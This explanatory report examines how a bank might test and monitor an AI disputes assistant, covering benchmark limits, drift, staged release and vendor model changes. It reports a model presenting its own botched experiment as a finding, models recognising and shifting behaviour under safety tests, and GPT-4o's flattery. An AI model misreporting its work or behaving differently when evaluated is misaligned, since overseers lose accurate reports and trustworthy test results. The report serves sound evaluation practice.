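A bank could try to save effort by relying on public benchmarks, which others have already run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has checked how well such scores predict performance on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders marked the results against the same list of requirements Epoch applies to employees.

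The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, treat 65% as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of the work if an employee had submitted it. The missing 35% could also be the hardest part. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

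In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Astra scored 65% on Epoch's own work and Fable scored 17 points higher. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees.

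Epoch's set of tasks is small, and another set might produce a different gap. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in fields such as finance, law and chip design, but finds it poor at software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a similar split in the previous version, which led Epoch's index overall but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points on software. The benchmarks also vary in quality. When Epoch reviewed eight of them in October, it verified one, judged three to be flawed, and lacked the information to assess the other four.

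So a public score may help a bank decide which models to try, but it is weak evidence of how any of them will handle disputes. Epoch's results suggest that trouble is more likely on tasks that call for judgement, since the models did better on clearly defined ones, such as coding and data analysis. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. Similarly, the assistant may sort double charges reliably long before it can be trusted with the cancelled holiday dispute.

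Epoch's scoring averages over requirements, which gives credit for partly correct work, but a customer needs the whole dispute handled properly. If handling a dispute takes four steps and the assistant gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, it gets only 81% of disputes entirely right. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from a stricter test, in which human judges decide whether a whole freelance project is at least as good as a professional's. The best model passed on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the benchmark first appeared. This scoring method would work well for a bank, but the pass rate itself means little there because the projects include architecture and animation.

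### Does a model behave the same way under test?

A conventional program cannot respond to being tested unless a programmer wrote code for it to do so. Language models increasingly produce reasoning that refers to the possibility of a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the reasoning of a model it tested before release frequently mentioned that the model might be under evaluation. Changing vendor is unlikely to avoid the issue. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models' recognition of tests had risen within months from almost none to nearly the level of American models.

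A model's recognising a test matters for acceptance only if it changes what the model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared agents' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour at similar moments in real use. In both settings, an agent partway through a long task came across a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to choose how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved well only when observed.

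Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the agents were told. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference to the results, but telling it what the test was meant to measure made a large one. A false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. The gap between tests and real use was also widest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose. The results therefore seem to depend on the model's guess about what the tester wants. The line that peralice added to Fable 5.2's prompt fits this explanation, since it mentioned both a benchmark and what the benchmark measured.

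Developers themselves have an incomplete picture. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos 5.2 model, which links signs of test awareness inside the model to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't correct the other results for it.

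The 3/n bound assumes that the tests are a random sample of the conditions in which the assistant will work. If the assistant behaves differently in tests, running 30,000 of them instead of 3,000 only gives a more precise estimate of its failure rate in tests, not in use. The bank can't simply add a safety margin either, because the direction of the difference may vary between models. OpenAI's models did worse in tests, but peralice's result suggests that others may do better.

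These experiments mostly concern temptations and restrictions, and an ordinary double charge gives a model much less to guess about, so the effect on the bank's test may be small. Testers can still take simple precautions. They can use real past disputes with the spelling mistakes left in, send them through the same interface as live ones, and avoid obviously artificial details, such as a customer called "Test User 4" who is owed exactly $100.00.

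### Parts that pass separately and fail together

Large banks will have several learned models working on the same customers, and each can pass its own test. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) simulates this situation with 200 components that approve or refuse credit for two groups of equally creditworthy applicants. The three researchers work at the Santander AI Lab, but the simulation uses no bank data. One group has short credit records, so the estimates for its members are less certain.

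Each component starts from an estimate of the applicant's creditworthiness and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

```
score = estimate - caution × uncertainty
```

Two applicants can have the same estimate of 0.7 and get different decisions. With caution at 0.4 and an illustrative pass mark of 0.5, the one with a long record and an uncertainty of 0.30 scores 0.58 and gets the credit. The one with a short record and an uncertainty of 0.65 scores 0.44 and doesn't. The control on each component checks that applicants with the same score get the same decision, and every component passes every time. Over 400 steps, the components grow more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses, and the gap between the two groups' approval rates grows from 5 percentage points to 41.

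The title attributes this to collective behaviour, but most of the failure would occur with one component. A single component with the same penalty would also approve fewer people with short records, and a test that compared approval rates by group would show it. The control missed the gap because it checked whether the procedure was consistent. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe the simulation as an illustration of a mechanism, not as proof that interacting agents discriminate. It best supports the conclusion that a bank that owes its customers fair outcomes has to test outcomes as well as procedure. Because the caution grows over time, a test on the first day would have found a gap of only five points, and that result would soon have been out of date.

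Permissions provide a clearer example of a failure that occurs only when components are combined, and the paper lists it as a separate type. Suppose the assistant can refund up to $50 without approval, and the bank adds a second agent that splits complicated complaints into separate disputes. Both agents work as intended, but a customer with a $200 complaint can now receive four $50 refunds that no staff member has seen. Testing either agent alone would not reveal this, but testing the whole process, from the customer's message to the payment, could.

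GPT-4o's flattery may have been a failure of this kind within a single model, caused by combining changes to training rather than combining agents. In both cases the remedy is to test the finished combination. For the assistant, that means testing the exact model, system prompt, search tool and permissions that the bank will use, together with any other systems that will serve the same customers.

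### What a redesigned test would look like

The bank can first decide which errors matter and how much. Missing a fraud in progress is far worse than filing a dispute under the wrong heading, so the bank might count a missed fraud as 100 errors. Signal65 weights errors this way when it compares models. Weighted totals are useful for choosing between two candidates, but they allow many small successes to offset a disaster. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues warn against such offsetting when a system can make payments or take actions that nobody can reverse. The worst errors therefore need a separate limit.

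For ordinary errors, the pass mark should be a rate with a stated level of confidence. Suppose the bank will accept up to one ordinary error in 200. In 3,000 randomly drawn disputes, an assistant at that limit would make 15 errors on average. Requiring zero errors in the test would fail almost every usable assistant. If the bank instead allows up to eight, an assistant at the limit has less than a 4% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of one in 500 has about an 85% chance.

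The bank can test the model on 3,000 past cases of fraud in progress, about a year and a half's worth, instead of relying on the 30 that turn up by chance. If the model mishandled none of them, the upper bound would fall from 200 mishandled frauds a year to two.

If staff adjust the system prompt after each failure and rerun the same 3,000 disputes, they end up fitting the prompt to the test. Using fresh disputes each time avoids this, but if staff test twenty different prompts that are all exactly at the limit, there is still a better than even chance that at least one will pass by luck. The bank should settle on a prompt using one set of disputes and then test it once on another.

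People who know the work should also be able to stop the release. Two experienced dispute handlers could use the assistant for a week without a script and block its release by writing down what bothers them. The bank should not override them on good numbers alone. It would then turn their worry into something it can count. If a handler feels that the assistant gives in too easily to angry customers, testers can write calm and angry versions of the same complaints and compare the refunds. If OpenAI had done the equivalent with its testers' unease, it might have had a measure of flattery before the launch.

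Release then happens in stages, and each stage is part of the test.

| Stage | Who decides the dispute | Disputes a day | What the bank can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Nobody, as the cases are closed | As many as reviewers can grade | Error rates by type, including rare types |
| Shadow running | Staff | All 550 | Whether the rates hold on current disputes |
| Limited release | The assistant, for a random 10% | About 55 | How customers react to its decisions |
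| Full release | The assistant, within its permissions | All 550 | Whether rare errors appear |

In shadow running, the assistant records what it would have done while staff make the real decision. This yields 30,000 trials in about eight weeks, under almost exactly the conditions of real use, without exposing customers to the assistant's errors. Reviewers can concentrate on disputes where the assistant and staff disagree, plus a sample where they agree, since both can be wrong.

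Shadow running can't show how customers will respond to the assistant, such as whether they will learn that a particular phrase produces a refund. A limited release can show this and keeps the damage small. If the assistant makes one error in 200, eight weeks at 10% of the volume produces about 15 errors, compared with 150 at full volume. The 10% should be a random sample of disputes. Volunteers, such as those in OpenAI's alpha phase, can point out unexpected problems, but they are not typical customers, so the assistant's error rate with them is a poor guide to its error rate with everyone else.

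A staged release helps only if someone measures the right thing at each stage. GPT-4o had a staged release of a sort, since it passed the A/B test before launch. OpenAI now uses a wider mix of methods. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, simulations of deployment, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which investigators search for failures. A bank could run a small audit of this kind by paying a few people to try to trick the assistant into giving them money.

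### Verdict: must be redesigned

Acceptance testing needs more than adapting for a learned model, even though the bank still runs cases and compares the results with a standard. A conventional test is informative because the system has a finite specification and written rules that treat whole groups of cases alike. A learned model has neither, so the redesigned test relies on random sampling, expert judgement and limited exposure, and it continues after the first customers are using the system. Ordinary acceptance testing still works for the written code around the model, such as the cap on refunds.

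The evidence that the old basis fails is strong. The sampling limits follow from arithmetic, and the GPT-4o case shows that a well-funded developer missed a serious fault despite running several kinds of test. The evidence on wording and on failures between agents is much weaker, consisting of a quick experiment and a stylised simulation. Little evidence shows how well the redesigned test works in practice. OpenAI adopted parts of it after a failure, but published its account of the new rules too early to include results.

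## How long does a passed test stay valid when the inputs change?

An acceptance test run in January samples the disputes customers send in January. If the assistant makes no errors on n test disputes, its error rate is bounded at about 3/n, but only for disputes from the same population. The assistant can become less accurate, even if neither the bank nor the vendor changes it, when summer brings more cancelled flights, a new subscription scam spreads, or a card network rewrites its rules.

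### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an input (the customer's message and the payment record) and y the right answer, such as "refund" or "refuse". P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y) is how often each answer is right, and P(y given x) is how likely an answer is to be right for a particular input.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of inputs | P(y given x) | Cancelled holidays become common in August |
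| Label shift | P(y), the mix of right answers | P(x given y) | After a data theft, more disputes are frauds, but each fraud reads like earlier ones |
| Concept shift | P(y given x) | Often P(x) | The card network extends the time limit for claims from 120 days to 150 |

Many writers use looser terms. In *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as synonyms.

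Covariate shift is harmful when the model is weak on the inputs that become common. Label shift changes how much staff can trust an output. Suppose the assistant flags 90% of frauds in progress and wrongly flags 5% of other disputes. If 1% of disputes are frauds in progress, only 15% of its flags are correct. If that share rises to 4%, the proportion of correct flags rises to 43%. Under concept shift, an answer that used to be right becomes wrong. For example, a claim made on day 130 reads the same as it did last month, but the bank should now accept it.

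### A worked example, and an index that can miss the problem

Suppose the assistant is right on 95% of ordinary disputes and 80% of a new kind, such as arguments over free trials that turned into paid subscriptions. Error rates this high would fail a test with a limit of one in 200, but they make the arithmetic easier to follow. The new kind grows from 5% of disputes to 30%:

```
before: 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.9425
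after:  0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.905
```

Accuracy falls from about 94.3% to 90.5%, and errors rise from 11,500 to 19,000 a year. If the bank tracked accuracy separately for each kind of dispute, it would see no change for either kind.

Credit-risk teams have long watched for such shifts with the population stability index (PSI). They sort cases into categories and compare each category's share now with its share in the original data:

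```
PSI = sum of (new share - old share) × ln(new share / old share)
    = (0.30 - 0.05) × ln(0.30 / 0.05) + (0.70 - 0.95) × ln(0.70 / 0.95)
    = 0.448 + 0.076
    = 0.52
```

Under the customary rule, a population stability index below 0.1 means no substantial change and one above 0.25 means a substantial change (*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, 2023). *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2.

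| Share of the new kind | Accuracy | Errors a year | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.3% | 11,500 | 0 |
| 10% | 93.5% | 13,000 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 92.0% | 16,000 | 0.23 |
| 30% | 90.5% | 19,000 | 0.52 |

At 30%, both rules trigger the alarm. At 20%, the bank already has 4,500 extra errors a year, but the index is still below 0.25.

The index measures change in the inputs, which is only loosely related to accuracy. If simple double charges had grown from 5% to 30% instead, the index would also be 0.52, though the assistant might be getting more disputes right. The index also depends on how staff categorize disputes. If they file the free-trial disputes under "goods not received", and that category's total stays about the same, the index hardly moves. If they create a category that had no cases in the original data, the index becomes infinite because the formula divides by zero. Small samples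 also raise the index by chance, to roughly 0.17 on an average day with 55 disputes in ten categories.

The index's most serious weakness is that it can't detect concept shift. When the card network extends the time limit, customers at first send the same claims as before. Every category keeps its share, so every logarithm in the formula is zero, and the index is zero too. But if nobody updates the assistant's instructions and 2% of disputes fall between day 120 and day 150, the assistant will wrongly refuse up to 4,000 customers a year. To notice this, the bank has to compare the assistant's decisions with the right answers.

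### What happened to models in use

In August 2020, the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks that held about 88% of UK bank assets. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports that about 35% of them said their machine-learning models had performed worse during the pandemic. The likely reasons included rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, in which lenders let borrowers pause or reduce payments. Forbearance looks like concept shift, because a missed payment no longer meant what it had in the training data.

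The survey collected impressions and did not measure how much accuracy the banks' models lost. Even so, the Bank of England's later article *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* concluded that banks needed more continuous monitoring than static tests provide.

A test result from one place may also fail to hold in another. In 2018 Epic Systems released software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Several external validations, including one in 2021, found that it performed poorly. Researchers usually measure such models by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops the condition than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that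 external validations of Epic's first version found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

The model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, which may have been part of the trouble, because a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) cites a test in which an early version scored 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47 after excluding predictions that followed the first signs of treatment planning. This is a flaw in how developers built and tested the model, so the case is weaker evidence about change over time than people sometimes assume.

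Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and let hospitals tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently alongside it. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set its alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, at least 74% of the flagged encounters did not involve sepsis. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

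The clearest recent case of change over time comes from breast screening. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested Google's system on mammograms from 2015 and 2016 of 115,973 British women. The system recommended recalling 6.5% of them for more tests. In 2023 the team ran it at 12 London sites, where it read new mammograms without influencing care. With a threshold based on the 2016 data, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other. The first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%, respectively.

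The system still ranked the images as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both periods, but its threshold was out of date. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The older data had contained a hint of the problem. Images from one manufacturer's newer scanner made up only 4% of that sample, and the system recalled 10.9% of the women scanned on it, against 6.3% for the same manufacturer's older scanner.

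In other studies, too, models kept ranking cases well while their predicted totals became inaccurate. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* applied an unchanged 2016 model of severe tooth loss to survey data up to 2024. AUROC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850, but the number of actual cases per 100 predicted fell from 101 in 2016 to 79 in 2024. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model trained on 2016 and 2017 data had a higher AUROC over the next six years than in training, so a hospital that monitored only the ranking would have thought the model was improving. Over the same period, its average daily error in predicting beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

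A model's age alone is a poor guide to when it will fail. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a Hong Kong model trained on patients from 2008 still reached an AUROC of 0.85 on patients from 2018, compared with 0.88 for one trained on 2017 data. By contrast, *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* reports that models trained on only basic data before the centre reorganised its staff scored between 0.32 and 0.38 afterwards. That is worse than guessing, because callers the models marked as likely to hang up were less likely to do so than the others.

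Vela and colleagues found some decline in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. *High Time for Pathology AI* rightly warns against reading this figure as the share of medical tools that will degrade. The studies above differ too much to support a standard lifetime for a test result. They suggest that specific events, such as a new scanner or a staff reorganisation, matter more than how much time has passed.

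### Right answers that come late, or never

Checking a system's accuracy requires knowing which women had cancer, and in breast screening that can take more than three years. Kelly and colleagues followed the women in the older data for 39 months and counted 2,001 cancers, of which screening had found 876. The system caught 91% of the cancers that screening found, but 54% of all 2,001. In London, the team adjusted the threshold mainly using recall rates, which were available immediately but don't show which recalls were justified.

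The bank would wait weeks or months, rather than years, to find out whether the assistant's decisions were correct, and in some cases it would never find out. A customer whom the assistant wrongly refuses may complain or may give up. A customer who gets an undeserved refund has no reason to complain, and the bank stops collecting evidence once it has paid. Complaints would therefore reveal some of the wrongful refusals but almost none of the undeserved refunds.

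A model can also change the outcome that people later use to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient had organ damage and doctors had both ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert might prompt doctors to do both, making the patient more likely to be counted as a case. Or early treatment might prevent the organ damage, and a useful alert would look like a false alarm.

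Automation can also remove the checker. Hospitals have traditionally audited X-ray reports by looking for disagreements between radiologists. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that these audits disappear when software reports the normal images on its own, and suggests that radiologists report a random selection of them. The bank could likewise have staff decide a random sample of disputes without seeing what the assistant decided. This takes staff time, but it supplies answers within days, including on refunds nobody would have questioned.

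### Annual retests or continuous monitoring?

Suppose staff decide 20 randomly chosen disputes a day in this way, at five minutes each. The bank can compare their decisions with the assistant's weekly or monthly, or it can skip the daily sample and retest the assistant on 3,000 disputes once a year. The table shows how each method would perform if accuracy suddenly fell from 94.3% to 90.5%. Each alarm level gives about a 3% chance of a false alarm per check.

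| | Annual retest | Monthly check | Weekly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes per check | 3,000 | 600 | 140 |
| Staff time a year | 250 hours | 600 hours | 600 hours |
| Errors that trigger an alarm | 197 | 46 | 14 |
| Chance that one check catches the fall | Almost 100% | 95% | 46% |
| Average delay | 6 months | About a month | About 2 weeks |
| Extra errors before the alarm | About 3,750 | About 600 | About 300 |
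| False alarms | 1 in 30 years | 1 in 3 years | 3 in 2 years |

The monthly check would take 350 more hours of work a year and avoid about 3,000 errors if such a fall occurred. That seems worthwhile, though less so if falls are rare or errors cost little to correct. The weekly check detects a fall sooner, but staff would have to investigate a false alarm more than once a year. Either check would take longer to detect a gradual decline.

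The more measures a bank watches, the more false alarms it gets. With 20 independent measures, each with a 3% chance of a false alarm per week, the bank will get at least one false alarm in almost half the weeks. Variation in the data can also make drift hard to spot, as Kelly and colleagues found with weekly recall rates and cancer detection. The London sites found only 73 cancers during the deployment, about a dozen a week, so one extra missed cancer would have changed a week's detection rate by about eight percentage points.

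Simple measures can still be useful. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 algorithms that its radiology department built and uses. Staff get daily automatic alerts about technical failures, look at trends weekly, and review each algorithm annually. A weekly count of how often each algorithm ran showed that two had dropped to zero. In one case, somebody had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the images no longer reached the algorithm. No accuracy test would have found this, because the algorithm had no outputs to grade. The clinic also counts how often users accept, reject or send back an algorithm's results. One new user caused a puzzling spike in these counts by responding to the wrong algorithm's results.

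Even with continuous monitoring, the bank still needs an annual retest on a large set of recent frauds. If 1% of disputes are frauds in progress, 20 disputes a day will include only about 73 of them in a year.

### How medical regulators are approaching the problem

The FDA has gone further than bank supervisors in asking how to measure performance after release, but has not settled on an answer. In its 2025 request for comments, it noted that static benchmarks "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". Some manufacturers replied that they already had suitable controls. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that Olympus, which makes endoscopes, wanted the FDA to rely on firms' existing quality management systems. This resembles the OCC's position on banks. Existing systems can handle complaints and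 defects well enough, but a complaints process would not have revealed the outdated threshold in London, where nobody was acting on the results.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The options include rerunning benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of outputs, and monitoring for drift. The discussion paper is nonbinding and is not guidance. The FDA has had a draft of broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime since January 2025, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is a priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

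The FDA has also hired ECRI, a healthcare safety non-profit, to help develop a way to track AI devices in hospitals. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, writes that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data and recruit hospitals until March 2027. The FDA has already authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, so the results will come long after many of them entered use. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's chief executive urges hospitals to decide, before buying a device, how they will detect its failures and who can take it offline.

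### Does an acceptance certificate need an expiry condition?

A passed test should expire, and events should trigger expiry more often than a fixed date does. The bank's certificate could state which kinds of dispute the test covered and in what proportions. It would lapse if the monthly sample showed too many errors, if a kind of dispute the test barely covered became common, or if the rules for a right answer changed. Tracking rule changes takes little work, because card networks and the bank's own policy staff normally announce them in advance, and someone only has to check whether each new rule affects the assistant. The certificate would also lapse when a vendor updated the model, if the bank learned of the update.

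A stability index is better used to start an investigation than to end a certificate, because it can rise when nothing is wrong. A fixed expiry date would limit how long a certificate stays valid if the other conditions miss a problem. That date could be a year after the test, though no study supports that exact period.

When the certificate lapses, a named manager at the bank could suspend the assistant's power to issue refunds instead of switching it off. The assistant would keep sorting disputes for staff, who would make the decisions until it passed a test on current cases. Those decisions would also supply the right answers for the new test.

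## What counts as a change when the vendor can alter the model?

Suppose the bank wants to raise the limit on refunds the disputes assistant can make without staff approval from $50 to $75. Under ordinary change management, the head of the disputes team writes a request describing the change and the reason for it. Colleagues assess how many refunds fall between the two limits, which other systems read the limit, and what a mistake could cost. Testers try the new limit on a copy of the system. Someone who neither requested the change nor will install it approves it. Engineers then release it at an agreed time, check that the live system behaves as expected, and restore the $50 limit if it doesn't.

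In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms since January 2025 to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all changes to their information and communication technology. Under a supplementary regulation, approvers must be independent of the people who request and install a change. The firm must document each change's purpose, scope, timing and expected outcome, and plan how to abort or reverse it. It also needs a procedure for emergency changes, which staff may assess and approve after installing them. Both texts are on EUR-Lex, the EU's online library of law. *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (Aquilina, 2026), written for Malta's financial regulator, encourages firms to test their rollback procedures as well as establish them.

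Besides assuming that the firm can see each change and bound its effects, this procedure assumes that the firm can undo it.

Banks were never very good at predicting the effects of changes. ING, a Dutch bank, made about 175,000 changes to its live systems in a year, and *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) linked about 2.4% of them to serious incidents. At Royal Bank of Canada, staff who request a change fill in a questionnaire about its risk. *SENTRY* (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026) reports that these questionnaires caught only about 20% of the changes that caused major incidents. Their replacement, a statistical model, caught 22 of 35 such changes in a test, but 18 of the 40 changes it flagged were harmless.

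Staff at both banks had logged their changes, so when something broke, an investigator could look up what had changed that day. A bank that rents a language model may have no log entry for a change the vendor made to it.

### What a pinned version fixes

Many things can change the assistant's behaviour, and the bank controls only some of them. A pinned version, a dated release that the vendor promises not to change before retiring it, keeps one of them constant.

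| What can change | Who can change it | Does a pinned version fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers that training adjusts) | The vendor | Yes, until retirement |
| System prompt | The bank, or the vendor in a ready-made product | No |
| Reasoning settings (how much the model works through before it answers) | The bank, if it sets them; otherwise the vendor's default applies | No |
| Retrieved data, such as the refund policy | The bank | No |
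| Tools, such as the payment system | The bank and its suppliers | No |
| Safety filters that block some inputs or outputs | The vendor, and the bank for any it adds | Not necessarily |
| Serving software and hardware | The vendor | No |

The last row matters in practice because faults in serving software made some of Claude's answers worse in 2025, even though the model had not changed. The bank can protect itself against changed defaults by setting every option explicitly, where the vendor still allows it.

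An undated model name does not guarantee that even the weights stay the same. OpenAI's name "chat-latest" points to the latest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI recommends other models for production use. On 7 October 2026, it changed the model behind that name. If a bank had been using "chat-latest" that day, the model would have changed without any change to the bank's own code.

Pinning also works only until the vendor shuts the version down. OpenAI keeps a deprecated model running until an announced shutdown date. Its *Deprecations* page records six months' notice for a group of audio and transcription models. The version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its date. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer using a dated version of GPT-5 mini asks whether it would be safe to switch to the undated name. The switch would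 avoid the announced change, but OpenAI could then change the model behind that name any number of times without notice.

Sometimes the host replaces the customer's model automatically. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* summarises a Microsoft schedule under which standard deployments of GPT-4o would retire on 31 March 2026, with automatic upgrades starting on 9 March. A bank planning for the later date could have been running a different model three weeks earlier than it expected.

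Pinning a version replaces a series of small, unseen changes with one large change that has a deadline. This is better for the bank, which can test a change it knows about. But once the vendor shuts down the old version, the bank can't go back to it. The bank needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the retired model, such as sending every dispute to staff or keeping a second vendor's model that has already passed the acceptance test. A bank that runs its own copy of an open model has no such deadline.

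DORA handles vendor changes mainly through reporting. A firm's board must have channels that inform it of relevant planned material changes at its technology suppliers. The board would not learn through these channels about an update the vendor considered too small to announce, even if the update changed how the assistant treats some customers.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) is the best-known early evidence of unannounced change. Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March and June versions of OpenAI's models. On one task, deciding whether each of 500 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

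All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried other numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither version could tell whether a number was prime, but the March version scored higher on the original test because its usual answer was correct for every number in it.

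The later version of the study used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, according to AIwire (2023). Of GPT-4's two scores, only the June one looks like guessing, so the better test answers part of the criticism. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor still saw no evidence of lost capability. They argued that the models' behaviour had changed in response to certain prompts, and that slightly different prompts would bring the capability back.

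This distinction hardly matters to the bank's customers, who get wrong decisions if the bank's unchanged prompt stops working after the vendor updates the model. It matters more to the engineers, who might be able to fix the problem by rewording the prompt. The bank's regression test also needs to include invalid claims. If every case were a valid claim, an update that made the assistant refund everybody would score 100%.

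### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In early March 2026, Anthropic began looking into complaints that Claude Code, its agent for writing software, had become worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published in April, traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

| Released | Change | Effect | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Faster but less capable answers | 7 April |
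| 26 March | Old reasoning cleared from sessions idle for over an hour | A fault cleared it again at every later turn | 10 April |
| 16 April | Length limits added to the system prompt | Worse code | 20 April |

Anthropic made the first change, setting the default to medium effort, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In its tests, medium effort had slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter, and a message in the product explained the new default. Most users left the setting at medium, but many complained, and Anthropic now calls the decision the wrong trade-off. The ordinary procedure had correctly identified the effect, but Anthropic misjudged how much its users would mind.

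The second change was meant to save time and money when users returned to an old session. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. The new code should have cleared this reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour, but a bug made it keep clearing the reasoning for the rest of the session. Claude continued with less and less of its earlier reasoning available, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

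This fault got past several human and automated code reviews, as well as unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, along with the related code they needed for context, Opus 4.7 found the fault but Opus 4.6 didn't.

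The third change is the most relevant to a bank because it required no technical skill. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction to its prompt to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic reverted the prompt immediately.

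The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. At first Anthropic could not easily distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. It needed weeks to find the causes, even though it had built the product, held every log and knew about every change. A bank would have had much less information.

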